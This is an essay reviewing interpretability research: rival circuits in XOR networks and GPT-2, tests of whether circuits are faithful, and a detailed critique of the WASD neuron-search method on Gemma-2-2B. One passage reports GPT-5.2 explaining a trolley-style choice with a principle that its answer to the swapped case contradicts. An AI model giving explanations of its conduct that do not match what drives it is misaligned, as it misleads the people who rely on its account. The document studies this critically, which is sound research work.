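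Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. They then ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 circuits gave the same answers as the full network on all the validation data.

They next looked for ways to describe each circuit as a combination of logic gates. A description splits each neuron's activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1, and the resulting gate has to be consistent with the neuron's inputs. Often more than one split works. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 on the input (0, 0), 0.5 on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1 on (1, 1). Splitting the range at 0.25 makes the neuron an OR gate, while splitting it at 0.75 makes it an AND gate. These choices multiply across neurons, and the 85 circuits had an average of 535.8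 consistent descriptions each, or 45,543 in total.

Some researchers instead start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "x₁ or x₂, but not both", or as "x₁ without x₂, or x₂ without x₁", and a network of this depth could implement 56 such formulas. Méloux and colleagues took two of them and tried to match their intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They tested each match with an *interchange intervention*, which sets a step and its neurons to the values they take on another input and checks that the algorithm and the network still agree. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. So even agreement under interventions did not show which algorithm the network uses.

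Across repeats of the experiment with different logic gates and random seeds, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. A network trained on more tasks may have less spare capacity for rival circuits. That would be encouraging for language models, but nobody can currently count their circuits to check.

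They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its small final layers contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output. Each circuit, combined with all the earlier layers, reproduces the whole network's output, so the network has at least 3,209 sufficient circuits.

These counts overstate the number of genuinely different explanations. The circuits did not have to be minimal, so a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. Some of the rival descriptions also come from requiring every neuron to be a logic gate. The neuron in the example above averages its inputs, so it is neither OR nor AND. Choosing the smallest circuit does not solve the problem, because Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely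 different account.

Language model behaviour can also have rival explanations. Yavuz found disjoint groups of neurons that could each flip the same answer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a method that looks for rival circuits by finding one circuit, then searching again with a penalty for reusing its edges. In GPT-2, this produced the paper's two perfectly accurate IOI circuits, which have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. The test set all edges outside the circuit to zero. The paper concludes that the model has several mechanisms that each support the task in normal operation, unlike backups that appear only after damage.

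One of the paper's results makes it doubtful that the second circuit is an independent mechanism. With every edge kept except those of the first circuit, the model's accuracy was 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. An independent second circuit should have kept working, since 1,193 of its 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 edges shared by both circuits are essential or the thousands of edges outside both circuits interfere. The paper also reports a sufficient circuit for IOI with just three edges. This result may reflect how little is needed to choose between two names when everything else is zero, more than how GPT-2 normally does it.

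### Different circuits that may share a mechanism

Two circuits can also differ in their parts and still be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues this for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. It used ACDC to find 75 circuits, three for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) and five kinds of prompt (four bands of word frequency and a mixture). In the largest model, circuits from different bands had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.37. The paper then tested whether these differences matter.

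| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Run a circuit on prompts from another sample of the same band | 99.0% to 101.7% of its original accuracy |
| Start with the edges common to all five kinds of prompt, then add those found for only one kind | accuracy on the other kinds rises 81% to 97% as much as on that kind |
| Keep only the edges found for at least three of the five kinds | recovers at least 99% of what the common edges lack, in models above 70 million parameters |
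| Replace the full model's activation at the last token with its activation on a prompt from another band | the output follows the other prompt at least 94% of the time, in models above 70 million parameters |

To check that these methods can detect a real difference, the study trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six of the trained models, direct ablations confirmed that the model used different components for the two rules. The mean Jaccard index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

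This control shows that the tests can distinguish mechanisms that follow different rules, but not that they can distinguish mechanisms that follow the same rule. In the model with two parallel routes to "Mary", the circuits {A1, A2} and {B1, B2} would each work on every prompt, so each would transfer perfectly to the other's prompts even though they share no components. Replacing activations has a similar weakness. It worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m, where the activation at the last token probably already contains the answer, however the model arrived at it.

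The shared edges are better evidence for a single mechanism. They include most of the attention heads thought to do the copying. In Pythia-1b, for example, every head labelled as an induction head in the study is in the core shared by all five kinds of prompt. The circuits therefore seem to share their main parts and differ mostly in the less important ones. According to the paper, the results are also consistent with several independent pathways, but only removing multiple circuits together could confirm those.

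Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about circuits found with different settings for IOI in GPT-2 small. Two circuits agreed on whether a prompt was answered correctly in 60.3% of cases. Mahale corrected this for chance with *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement we would expect if the two circuits made their mistakes independently. Kappa was 0.015, which implies an expected agreement of 59.7%, so the circuits agreed barely more than chance. Mahale concludes that they are not interchangeable in function.

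*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports much higher agreement, between 78% and 93% in the four larger Pythia models. Mahale used the same measure as that paper, so the results are comparable, but most of the difference comes from how accurate the circuits are. The ACDC circuits in those four models were right 88% to 96% of the time. If two circuits are each right 88% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of prompts. At 96% accuracy, they agree on 92%. This nearly matches the reported range, so kappa would probably be low for the Pythia circuits as well.

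Mahale's result also has weaknesses. A third of the circuits had only ten edges and were right about 51% of the time, so they hardly performed the task. The largest circuits were right 95% of the time, which leaves few errors for kappa to compare. If one circuit is right on every prompt and the other makes only one mistake, kappa is still zero. The random seeds also select the prompts, so if Mahale scored each circuit on its own sample, kappa would automatically be near zero.

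Agreement on individual prompts is weak evidence about whether two circuits share a mechanism, and so is disagreement. Incomplete copies of the same mechanism can fail on different prompts if they are missing different edges, and separate mechanisms agree on every prompt if they are always right. The transfer tests usefully show that circuits can replace one another on a task, but they compare only outputs.

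### Outputs, interventions and counterfactuals

We can compare a circuit with the model in three increasingly informative ways. *Agreement in outputs* means that both give the same answer to the same input. *Agreement under interventions* means that changing a component inside the circuit has the same effect on both, and changing one outside the circuit has no effect on the model. *Agreement under counterfactuals* concerns combinations of two inputs, such as what the model would answer if the circuit processed one prompt and everything else processed another.

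An experiment on another small XOR network shows how much each comparison can establish. Researchers trained the network on slightly noisy inputs and listed all its circuits. Several gave the correct output on all four inputs, and two of the best, numbered 34 and 44, contained different neurons.

Comparing outputs could not settle whether circuit 34 or circuit 44 was better. With noise added to the inputs, circuit 34 gave the network's answer more often, but on the input (0, 0), circuit 44's logits seemed to follow the network's more closely. Inputs far outside the training range, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), did not distinguish them either. The ranking also depended on the network's training. When the researchers trained it without noise, the leading circuits were 44 and 47, and 44 did better on noisy inputs while 47 did better on distant ones.

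Interventions helped slightly to distinguish the circuits. When the researchers gave the shared neurons other values from their normal range, circuit 34 followed the network's changes a little more closely than circuit 44 did. With extreme values, nearly every circuit passed, probably because the neurons' activation function is flat there and hides any difference. Changing neurons outside the circuits had little effect when the values were normal, but extreme values changed the network's output for both circuits, so neither circuit contains everything that can affect the answer.

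For the counterfactual comparison, the researchers treated the circuit as one block and the rest of the network as another. In each of four tests, they ran the network on one input and overwrote one block with its values from a second input. The last column shows how the circuit {A1, A2} would perform in the two-route model if neither route works on the corrupted prompt.

| Property | Prompt the model reads | Block overwritten | Passes if the ordinary answer | {A1, A2} |
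|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | corrupted | the circuit, with ordinary values | returns | passes |
| Necessity | ordinary | the circuit, with corrupted values | disappears | fails |
| Completeness | corrupted | everything else, with ordinary values | does not return | fails |
| Independence | ordinary | everything else, with corrupted values | remains | passes |

In the XOR network, several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Only circuit 34 had the highest scores for completeness and independence, which distinguished it from circuit 44. The completeness and independence tests overwrite the part of the network that the explanation leaves out, so they can show whether that part also produces the answer or affects it.

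Even this did not identify a single circuit. Several versions of circuit 34 had the same neurons but different connections, and they all had the same four scores. The highest score only ranks a circuit relative to the other candidates, and the experiment used one tiny network with four inputs. The experiment is better evidence that output agreement is too weak than that counterfactual tests are strong enough.

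### Two standards for a faithful explanation

Researchers disagree about whether sufficiency alone can show that an explanation is faithful. One view is that it never can, and that an explanation should be called faithful only if it correctly predicts the results of new interventions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for this kind of standard in the related case of natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activation into a short English text and then try to reconstruct the activation from the text. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that its claims about the activation are true.

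They contrast this with an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The proposed explanation was that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital. To test this, the researchers replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have shown that the explanation was wrong. A sufficiency score is a much less independent test, because the search selected the circuit for scoring well.

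The two-route model supports this view, because anyone who takes {A1, A2} to be the whole mechanism will wrongly predict that removing A1 stops the model from answering "Mary". No further test of the circuit in isolation would reveal the mistake.

Successful predictions about interventions do not prove an explanation. In the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues studied, two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which researchers changed the text for an activation from "even numbers are rewarded" to "even numbers are penalised" and steered the model with the resulting difference. The model's choices changed accordingly, which shows that the activation influences them. But the activation could represent a belief, an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers, and the experiment cannot distinguish these because all three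 would produce the same change.

The other view is that every explanation is relative to a set of inputs and interventions, and that an explanation which predicts the model's behaviour on that set is faithful enough for its purpose. Madsen and colleagues build this into their definition. For them, an explanation is faithful with respect to a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if the change it predicts in a logit is always close to the observed change:

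$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi.$$

They also require that training has prepared the model for the interventions, as it has for masked words in their own model. This second condition is well justified, because if faithfulness required agreement under all possible interventions, probably only the full model would qualify. In the small XOR network, extreme values outside the circuit changed the answer for every circuit. Any explanation simpler than the model will fail under some interventions, but a researcher can at least report which ones.

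Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, apply a similar standard to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. In their view, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They measure the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

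If an observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, for example, the score is 0.25. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. So the explanations contained information about the models' behaviour, whether or not they described the internal computation.

An explanation can match a model's answer perfectly and still fail to predict its answer to a related question. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it avoided taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, contradicting its explanation. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers, which were also language models, to the wrong prediction.

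On both views, a sufficiency score is not enough by itself. Replacing everything outside a circuit is only one intervention, and the search already used it to find the circuit. By Madsen and colleagues' definition, the circuit {A1, A2} can be faithful for that intervention. But if removing A1 is predicted to lower the logit of "Mary" by 3 and changes nothing, the error is 3, and the circuit is not faithful for a family of interventions that includes removing single components.

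The remaining disagreement is about explanations that predict equally well on the chosen set. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept such cases. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. This is a good argument for accepting rival explanations that agree on every experiment anyone could run. It doesn't apply to {A1, A2} and {B1, B2}, which make different predictions about the effect of removing A1.

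The relative standard also works only if people apply the explanation within the set of cases the researcher tested. A circuit that predicts answers on ordinary prompts may be enough for someone who wants to know which inputs matter, but not for someone who wants to stop a behaviour by deleting the circuit. Deletion is outside the tested set, and a second route may then produce the same behaviour. The first view is therefore safer whenever a claim about how the model works will guide a change to it, and the researcher should test that change before relying on the explanation.

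## A published validation examined step by step

WASD, a method that Yu and colleagues released in March 2026, searches for the smallest set of neurons that keeps a language model's next token the same when the prompt is reworded. It is worth examining because it has a stated threshold, a pruning step and a stability test, and its headline results look strong. Haonan Yu's *Publications* page lists three conference papers from 2026 but not this one, so the preprint seems to be the current version.

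### How WASD builds an explanation

WASD explains one prompt at a time. Each explanation is a *rule*, which lists some neurons and a fixed value for each. To test a rule, WASD forces the neurons to those values, runs Gemma-2-2B on altered versions of the prompt, and calculates the precision. The search has six steps:

1. Delete or replace words in the prompt to create its neighbourhood.
2. Run Circuit Tracer on each altered prompt, and record every neuron's activation and its estimated contribution to the output token.
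3. Multiply each neuron's highest recorded activation by 6.5. This is the value that a rule will force on it.
4. Sort the neurons by their average contribution, and start with an empty rule.
5. Go down the list, keeping a neuron if forcing it raises the precision and discarding it otherwise. Stop when the precision reaches 0.9.
6. Try removing each neuron from the rule, and leave it out if the precision stays at 0.9 or above.

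Circuit Tracer is a method from the AI company Anthropic for building attribution graphs. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe a software library for it in *circuit-tracer*. The method imitates each MLP layer with a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network with many more features, few of which are active at once. The nodes in its graphs are these features, so they are almost certainly what Yu and colleagues call neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features correspond to single neurons of the model, but that some features for the word "red" correspond to combinations of about four. A rule with one member may therefore stand for several of the model's own neurons.

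How certain we can be that a rule is minimal depends on its size. If WASD returns one neuron, the rule is the smallest possible for those edits and values, because the empty rule has already failed. If it returns two, a single neuron further down the list might have been enough, but the search stopped before trying it. For rules of three or more, even local minimality is uncertain, because WASD makes only one pruning pass and forcing extra neurons can lower the precision. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the best solution.

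### The reported results

Yu and colleagues tested WASD on 1,820 sentences from the sentiment dataset SST-2 and 2,191 paraphrased factual prompts from CounterFact. For comparison, they forced the 3, 5 or 10 neurons that Circuit Tracer ranked highest on each prompt, using a multiplier tuned separately for each number of neurons. Their *instability* score is 1 minus the Jaccard index between the neurons found for a prompt and those found after adding a neutral phrase in front of it, so 0 is best.

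| Neurons forced | Precision, SST-2 | Instability, SST-2 | Precision, CounterFact | Instability, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASD (average 1.53 on SST-2, 2.82 on CounterFact) | 91.92% | 0.048 | 92.60% | 0.103 |
| Circuit Tracer's top 3 | 46.37% | 0.166 | 48.04% | 0.212 |
| Circuit Tracer's top 5 | 40.88% | 0.190 | 48.69% | 0.250 |
| Circuit Tracer's top 10 | 30.95% | 0.052 | 50.33% | 0.260 |

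The attribution graph took 37.9 seconds on average, and the search took another 43.85 seconds on eight GPUs.

WASD's search keeps adding neurons until precision reaches 90%, so its average of about 92% mostly shows that the search usually succeeds. The Circuit Tracer baselines choose their neurons without measuring precision, which makes WASD's lead over them less impressive than it looks. The comparison also shows that amplifying highly ranked neurons is not enough by itself, since precision on SST-2 fell as the number of forced neurons rose from three to ten.

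WASD was clearly more stable than the baselines on CounterFact, but on SST-2 its instability (0.048 ± 0.056) was indistinguishable from that of the ten highest-ranked neurons (0.052 ± 0.037).

It is also unclear what behaviour the SST-2 rules explain. Yu and colleagues call the task sentiment classification, but they do not describe instructing the model to classify sentiment. If the model simply continued each review, the next token may often have been a punctuation mark or a line break, from which we could learn nothing about how it judges sentiment.

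### Searches that may have failed

The search can end without reaching the required precision, although Yu and colleagues state that it must reach it because the candidates include neurons for all the input tokens. The algorithm considers each candidate only once, so it can run out of candidates first. If two neurons raise the precision only when forced together, like v₂ and v₄ in the XOR network, the search may discard both and miss the rule that would have passed.

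Including every neuron among the candidates would not guarantee success either. WASD forces neurons to 6.5 times their highest value, and we have no reason to expect the model to give its original answer when thousands of neurons are that active. It probably would give that answer if we instead forced every neuron to its value on the original prompt.

The reported margins of error suggest that some searches failed. On CounterFact, the 95% interval for the average precision is ±0.69 percentage points. If this is the usual interval over all 2,191 prompts, the standard deviation of precision across prompts was about 16.5 points. If every rule had reached 90% precision, it could have been at most 4.4 points. The figures would fit, for example, a precision of 96% on most prompts and about 12% on the remaining 4%.

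For the SST-2 interval of ±1.34 points to cover all 1,820 sentences, the percentages would have to vary more than is possible with an average of 91.92%. The interval must therefore cover fewer sentences or measure something else, and the same could be true of the CounterFact interval. By similar reasoning, WASD's instability score on SST-2 comes from at most about 56 sentences, if its interval is the usual one. A count of the searches that ended below 90% would show how often WASD fails, and the number of prompts behind each figure would resolve the questions about the intervals.

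The size of the neighbourhood is also unreported. WASD needs an attribution graph for every altered prompt. If each graph takes 37.9 seconds and each prompt has 50 altered versions, building the graphs for both datasets one after another would take 88 days. Perhaps the neighbourhoods were much smaller, or the 37.9 seconds covers a whole neighbourhood. If a neighbourhood had only ten altered prompts, a rule could reach a precision of 0.9 largely by luck.

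### Missing controls

WASD measures the precision of the empty rule at the start of every search, but Yu and colleagues do not report it. If the next token stayed the same in 85% of the edits without any intervention, a precision of 92% would be a small gain. The baselines suggest the true figure is much lower. Holding the ten highest-ranked neurons at their original values should seldom give lower precision than leaving the model alone. If Yu and colleagues tried a multiplier of 1, the empty rule's precision was therefore probably no higher than about 31% on SST-2 and 48% on CounterFact. This is only a guess, because the paper does not list the multipliers.

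Some rules may also be empty. If the empty rule passes, pruning removes every neuron, and the result counts as a rule of size zero. The average size of 1.53 could therefore include prompts on which no neuron was necessary.

The paper reports no control with random neurons. A fair control would use the same search as WASD, but with the candidates in random order or drawn only from neurons with small estimated contributions. If this search also found rules of one or two neurons, many different neurons could keep the output unchanged, and we would learn little about the model from the ones WASD happened to return.

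Yu and colleagues also do not describe separate inputs for tuning, or say whether they scored the final rules on new edits. It is unclear what type of edit they used, because their definition of precision uses deletions and replacements, but their example from the experiment is adding neutral phrases to the front of the prompt. Adding a phrase is probably a much easier test than removing the subject.

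The stability test has its own bias because it uses only phrases that leave the output unchanged. A neuron that directly promotes "Paris" is likely to rank near the top whenever the model answers "Paris", even if the added phrase has changed how the model arrives at that answer. We would therefore expect a low instability score from such neurons.

### Controlling an output and explaining it

Yu and colleagues describe fixing the neurons to "their original activation states", but the algorithm uses quite different values. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the original prompt and at most 3 on the altered ones. WASD forces it to 6.5 × 3 = 19.5, nearly ten times its original value. A rule that worked at the original values would be much better evidence about the mechanism.

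Amplifying a neuron can make it determine the answer even when the model normally relies mostly on other neurons. Suppose this neuron adds 0.8 to the logit of "Paris" when its activation is 3, and that its effect grows in proportion. At an activation of 19.5, it adds 5.2. The extra 4.4 raises the odds of "Paris" over any token whose logit stays the same by a factor of about 80, though normalisation in later layers would weaken the effect somewhat.

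Suppose the original prompt is "The capital of France is" and an edit replaces "France" with "Italy". A good explanation of how the model answers the question should account for the change from "Paris" to "Rome". Under WASD's criterion, forcing the neuron counts as a success if the model still answers "Paris", so a neuron that produced "Paris" after any prompt would score highest.

Yu and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that too large a multiplier could reduce the method to "an analysis of a single neuron's preferred output". They say they avoid this by choosing the multiplier that gives the highest precision. But high precision doesn't rule out the problem, because a neuron that always produces its preferred token has a precision of 100%. Rules on SST-2 contain only 1.53 neurons on average, so many of them may simply describe a neuron's preferred token.

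The distinction between controlling an output and explaining it also applies to steering vectors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a vector which reliably makes a model refuse requests is a way to control the model. To claim that the model itself uses this vector to decide whether to refuse, a researcher needs further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of input and interventions that combine properly with the model's other computations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that forcing a feature can bypass the earlier computation that normally produces it. In the example, WASD might find the neuron that promotes "Paris" but leave out everything that connects "France" to it.

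There is a reasonable case for forcing neurons anyway. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, used steering because removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be involved in. Other features carried the same information, often at other tokens, so removal understated each feature's role. Adding a signal avoids this problem, which is a good reason to use amplification to find out what a neuron *can* do. But amplification doesn't show how much the model depends on that neuron at its normal activation, and the study lists the unnatural activations as a limitation.

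A stricter approach separates the claims and tests each one. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) distinguishes association, control, sufficiency and use, and tests sufficiency and use only at values that occur on natural inputs. By that standard, WASD's results are evidence of control but not yet of sufficiency, even though WASD defines its rules as sufficient conditions.

WASD also has no removal test. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), by contrast, ablates large groups of neurons, narrows the search to single neurons whose removal affects the behaviour, and then looks for readable rules that predict when those neurons matter. This method can miss important neurons when other neurons compensate for their removal, but the neurons it finds have an effect at the values they take when the model runs normally.

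### The language-switching test

In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues looked for neurons that make the model write in Chinese. They ran WASD on a few Chinese prompts, such as one asking for the largest ocean on Earth, and a second language model judged whether the output met the requirement. They then forced the neurons it found while Gemma-2-2B completed English prompts from CounterFact. A language detector classified 89.4% of the completions as Chinese. The figure was 60.4% when they used the prompt to get Chinese output and 14.8% with Circuit Tracer's five highest-ranked neurons.

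This is the paper's best evidence of generalisation, because the neurons were identified using a handful of Chinese prompts and worked on English ones. The effect is also large enough to be useful to someone who only wants to control the output language.

The evidence that the text still makes sense is weaker. Yu and colleagues measured the similarity in meaning between each English prompt and its continuation, which averaged 0.287 for WASD, 0.244 for prompting and 0.218 for Circuit Tracer. These scores are weak support for their conclusion that the model kept the meaning of the prompts, because a continuation, unlike a translation, might score low even if it were perfect, and the paper gives no score for correct Chinese continuations. The fluency comparison with prompting is also inconclusive, because the margin of error on the prompting score is larger than the score itself.

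The experiment also doesn't show that the model normally uses these neurons to choose its language. To test that, one could suppress them on Chinese prompts and see whether the model stops writing Chinese. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues did something similar with Spanish in the same model. After the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al", they set the features for Spanish to −2 times their original values, and the model continued in English. This is better evidence that the model relies on those features, although it comes from one prompt and negative activations never occur naturally in a transcoder. Setting the features to their values on an English prompt would avoid negative activations.

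### A few more runs

The results support a fairly specific claim. For most of the tested prompts, forcing one to three neurons far above their usual activation keeps Gemma-2-2B's next token the same under the edits used. Anyone who wants to hold an output fixed may find that valuable. A claim about how the model chooses the token needs more, but the extra work would be modest because the rules are so small:

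1. *Report figures from the existing runs.* These include the precision of the empty rule, the share of searches that reached 0.9, and the precision and rule size at each multiplier in the grid search.
2. *Score the finished rules on new edits.* The paper should also state how many edits it used.
3. *Use natural values.* Hold the same neurons at their values on the original prompt and measure the precision again. If it falls to the level of the empty rule, the result depends on amplification.
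4. *Force the neurons on an unrelated prompt.* *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures a feature's effect on the output by amplifying it after the neutral phrase "In my experience,". If a WASD rule produces its token there too, its neurons promote that token regardless of the question. The same study found that features with strong effects on the output of Gemma-2-2B appear mainly in later layers, so reporting the layer of each neuron would also help.
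5. *Take the neurons away.* On the original prompt, replace their activations with values from similar prompts that have different answers. If the output changes, the model relies on them there. If it doesn't, repeat the test with likely backups replaced as well.
6. *Search among other neurons.* Run the same search on randomly ordered candidates, and again with the neurons from the first rule excluded. This would show how many different rules can hold the same output in place.

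The third and fifth runs matter most for the claim about mechanism. If a rule preserved the answer at natural values, and the answer changed when the neurons received values from other prompts, that would be good evidence that the model uses those neurons on that prompt. A researcher would still have to find out what activates them.
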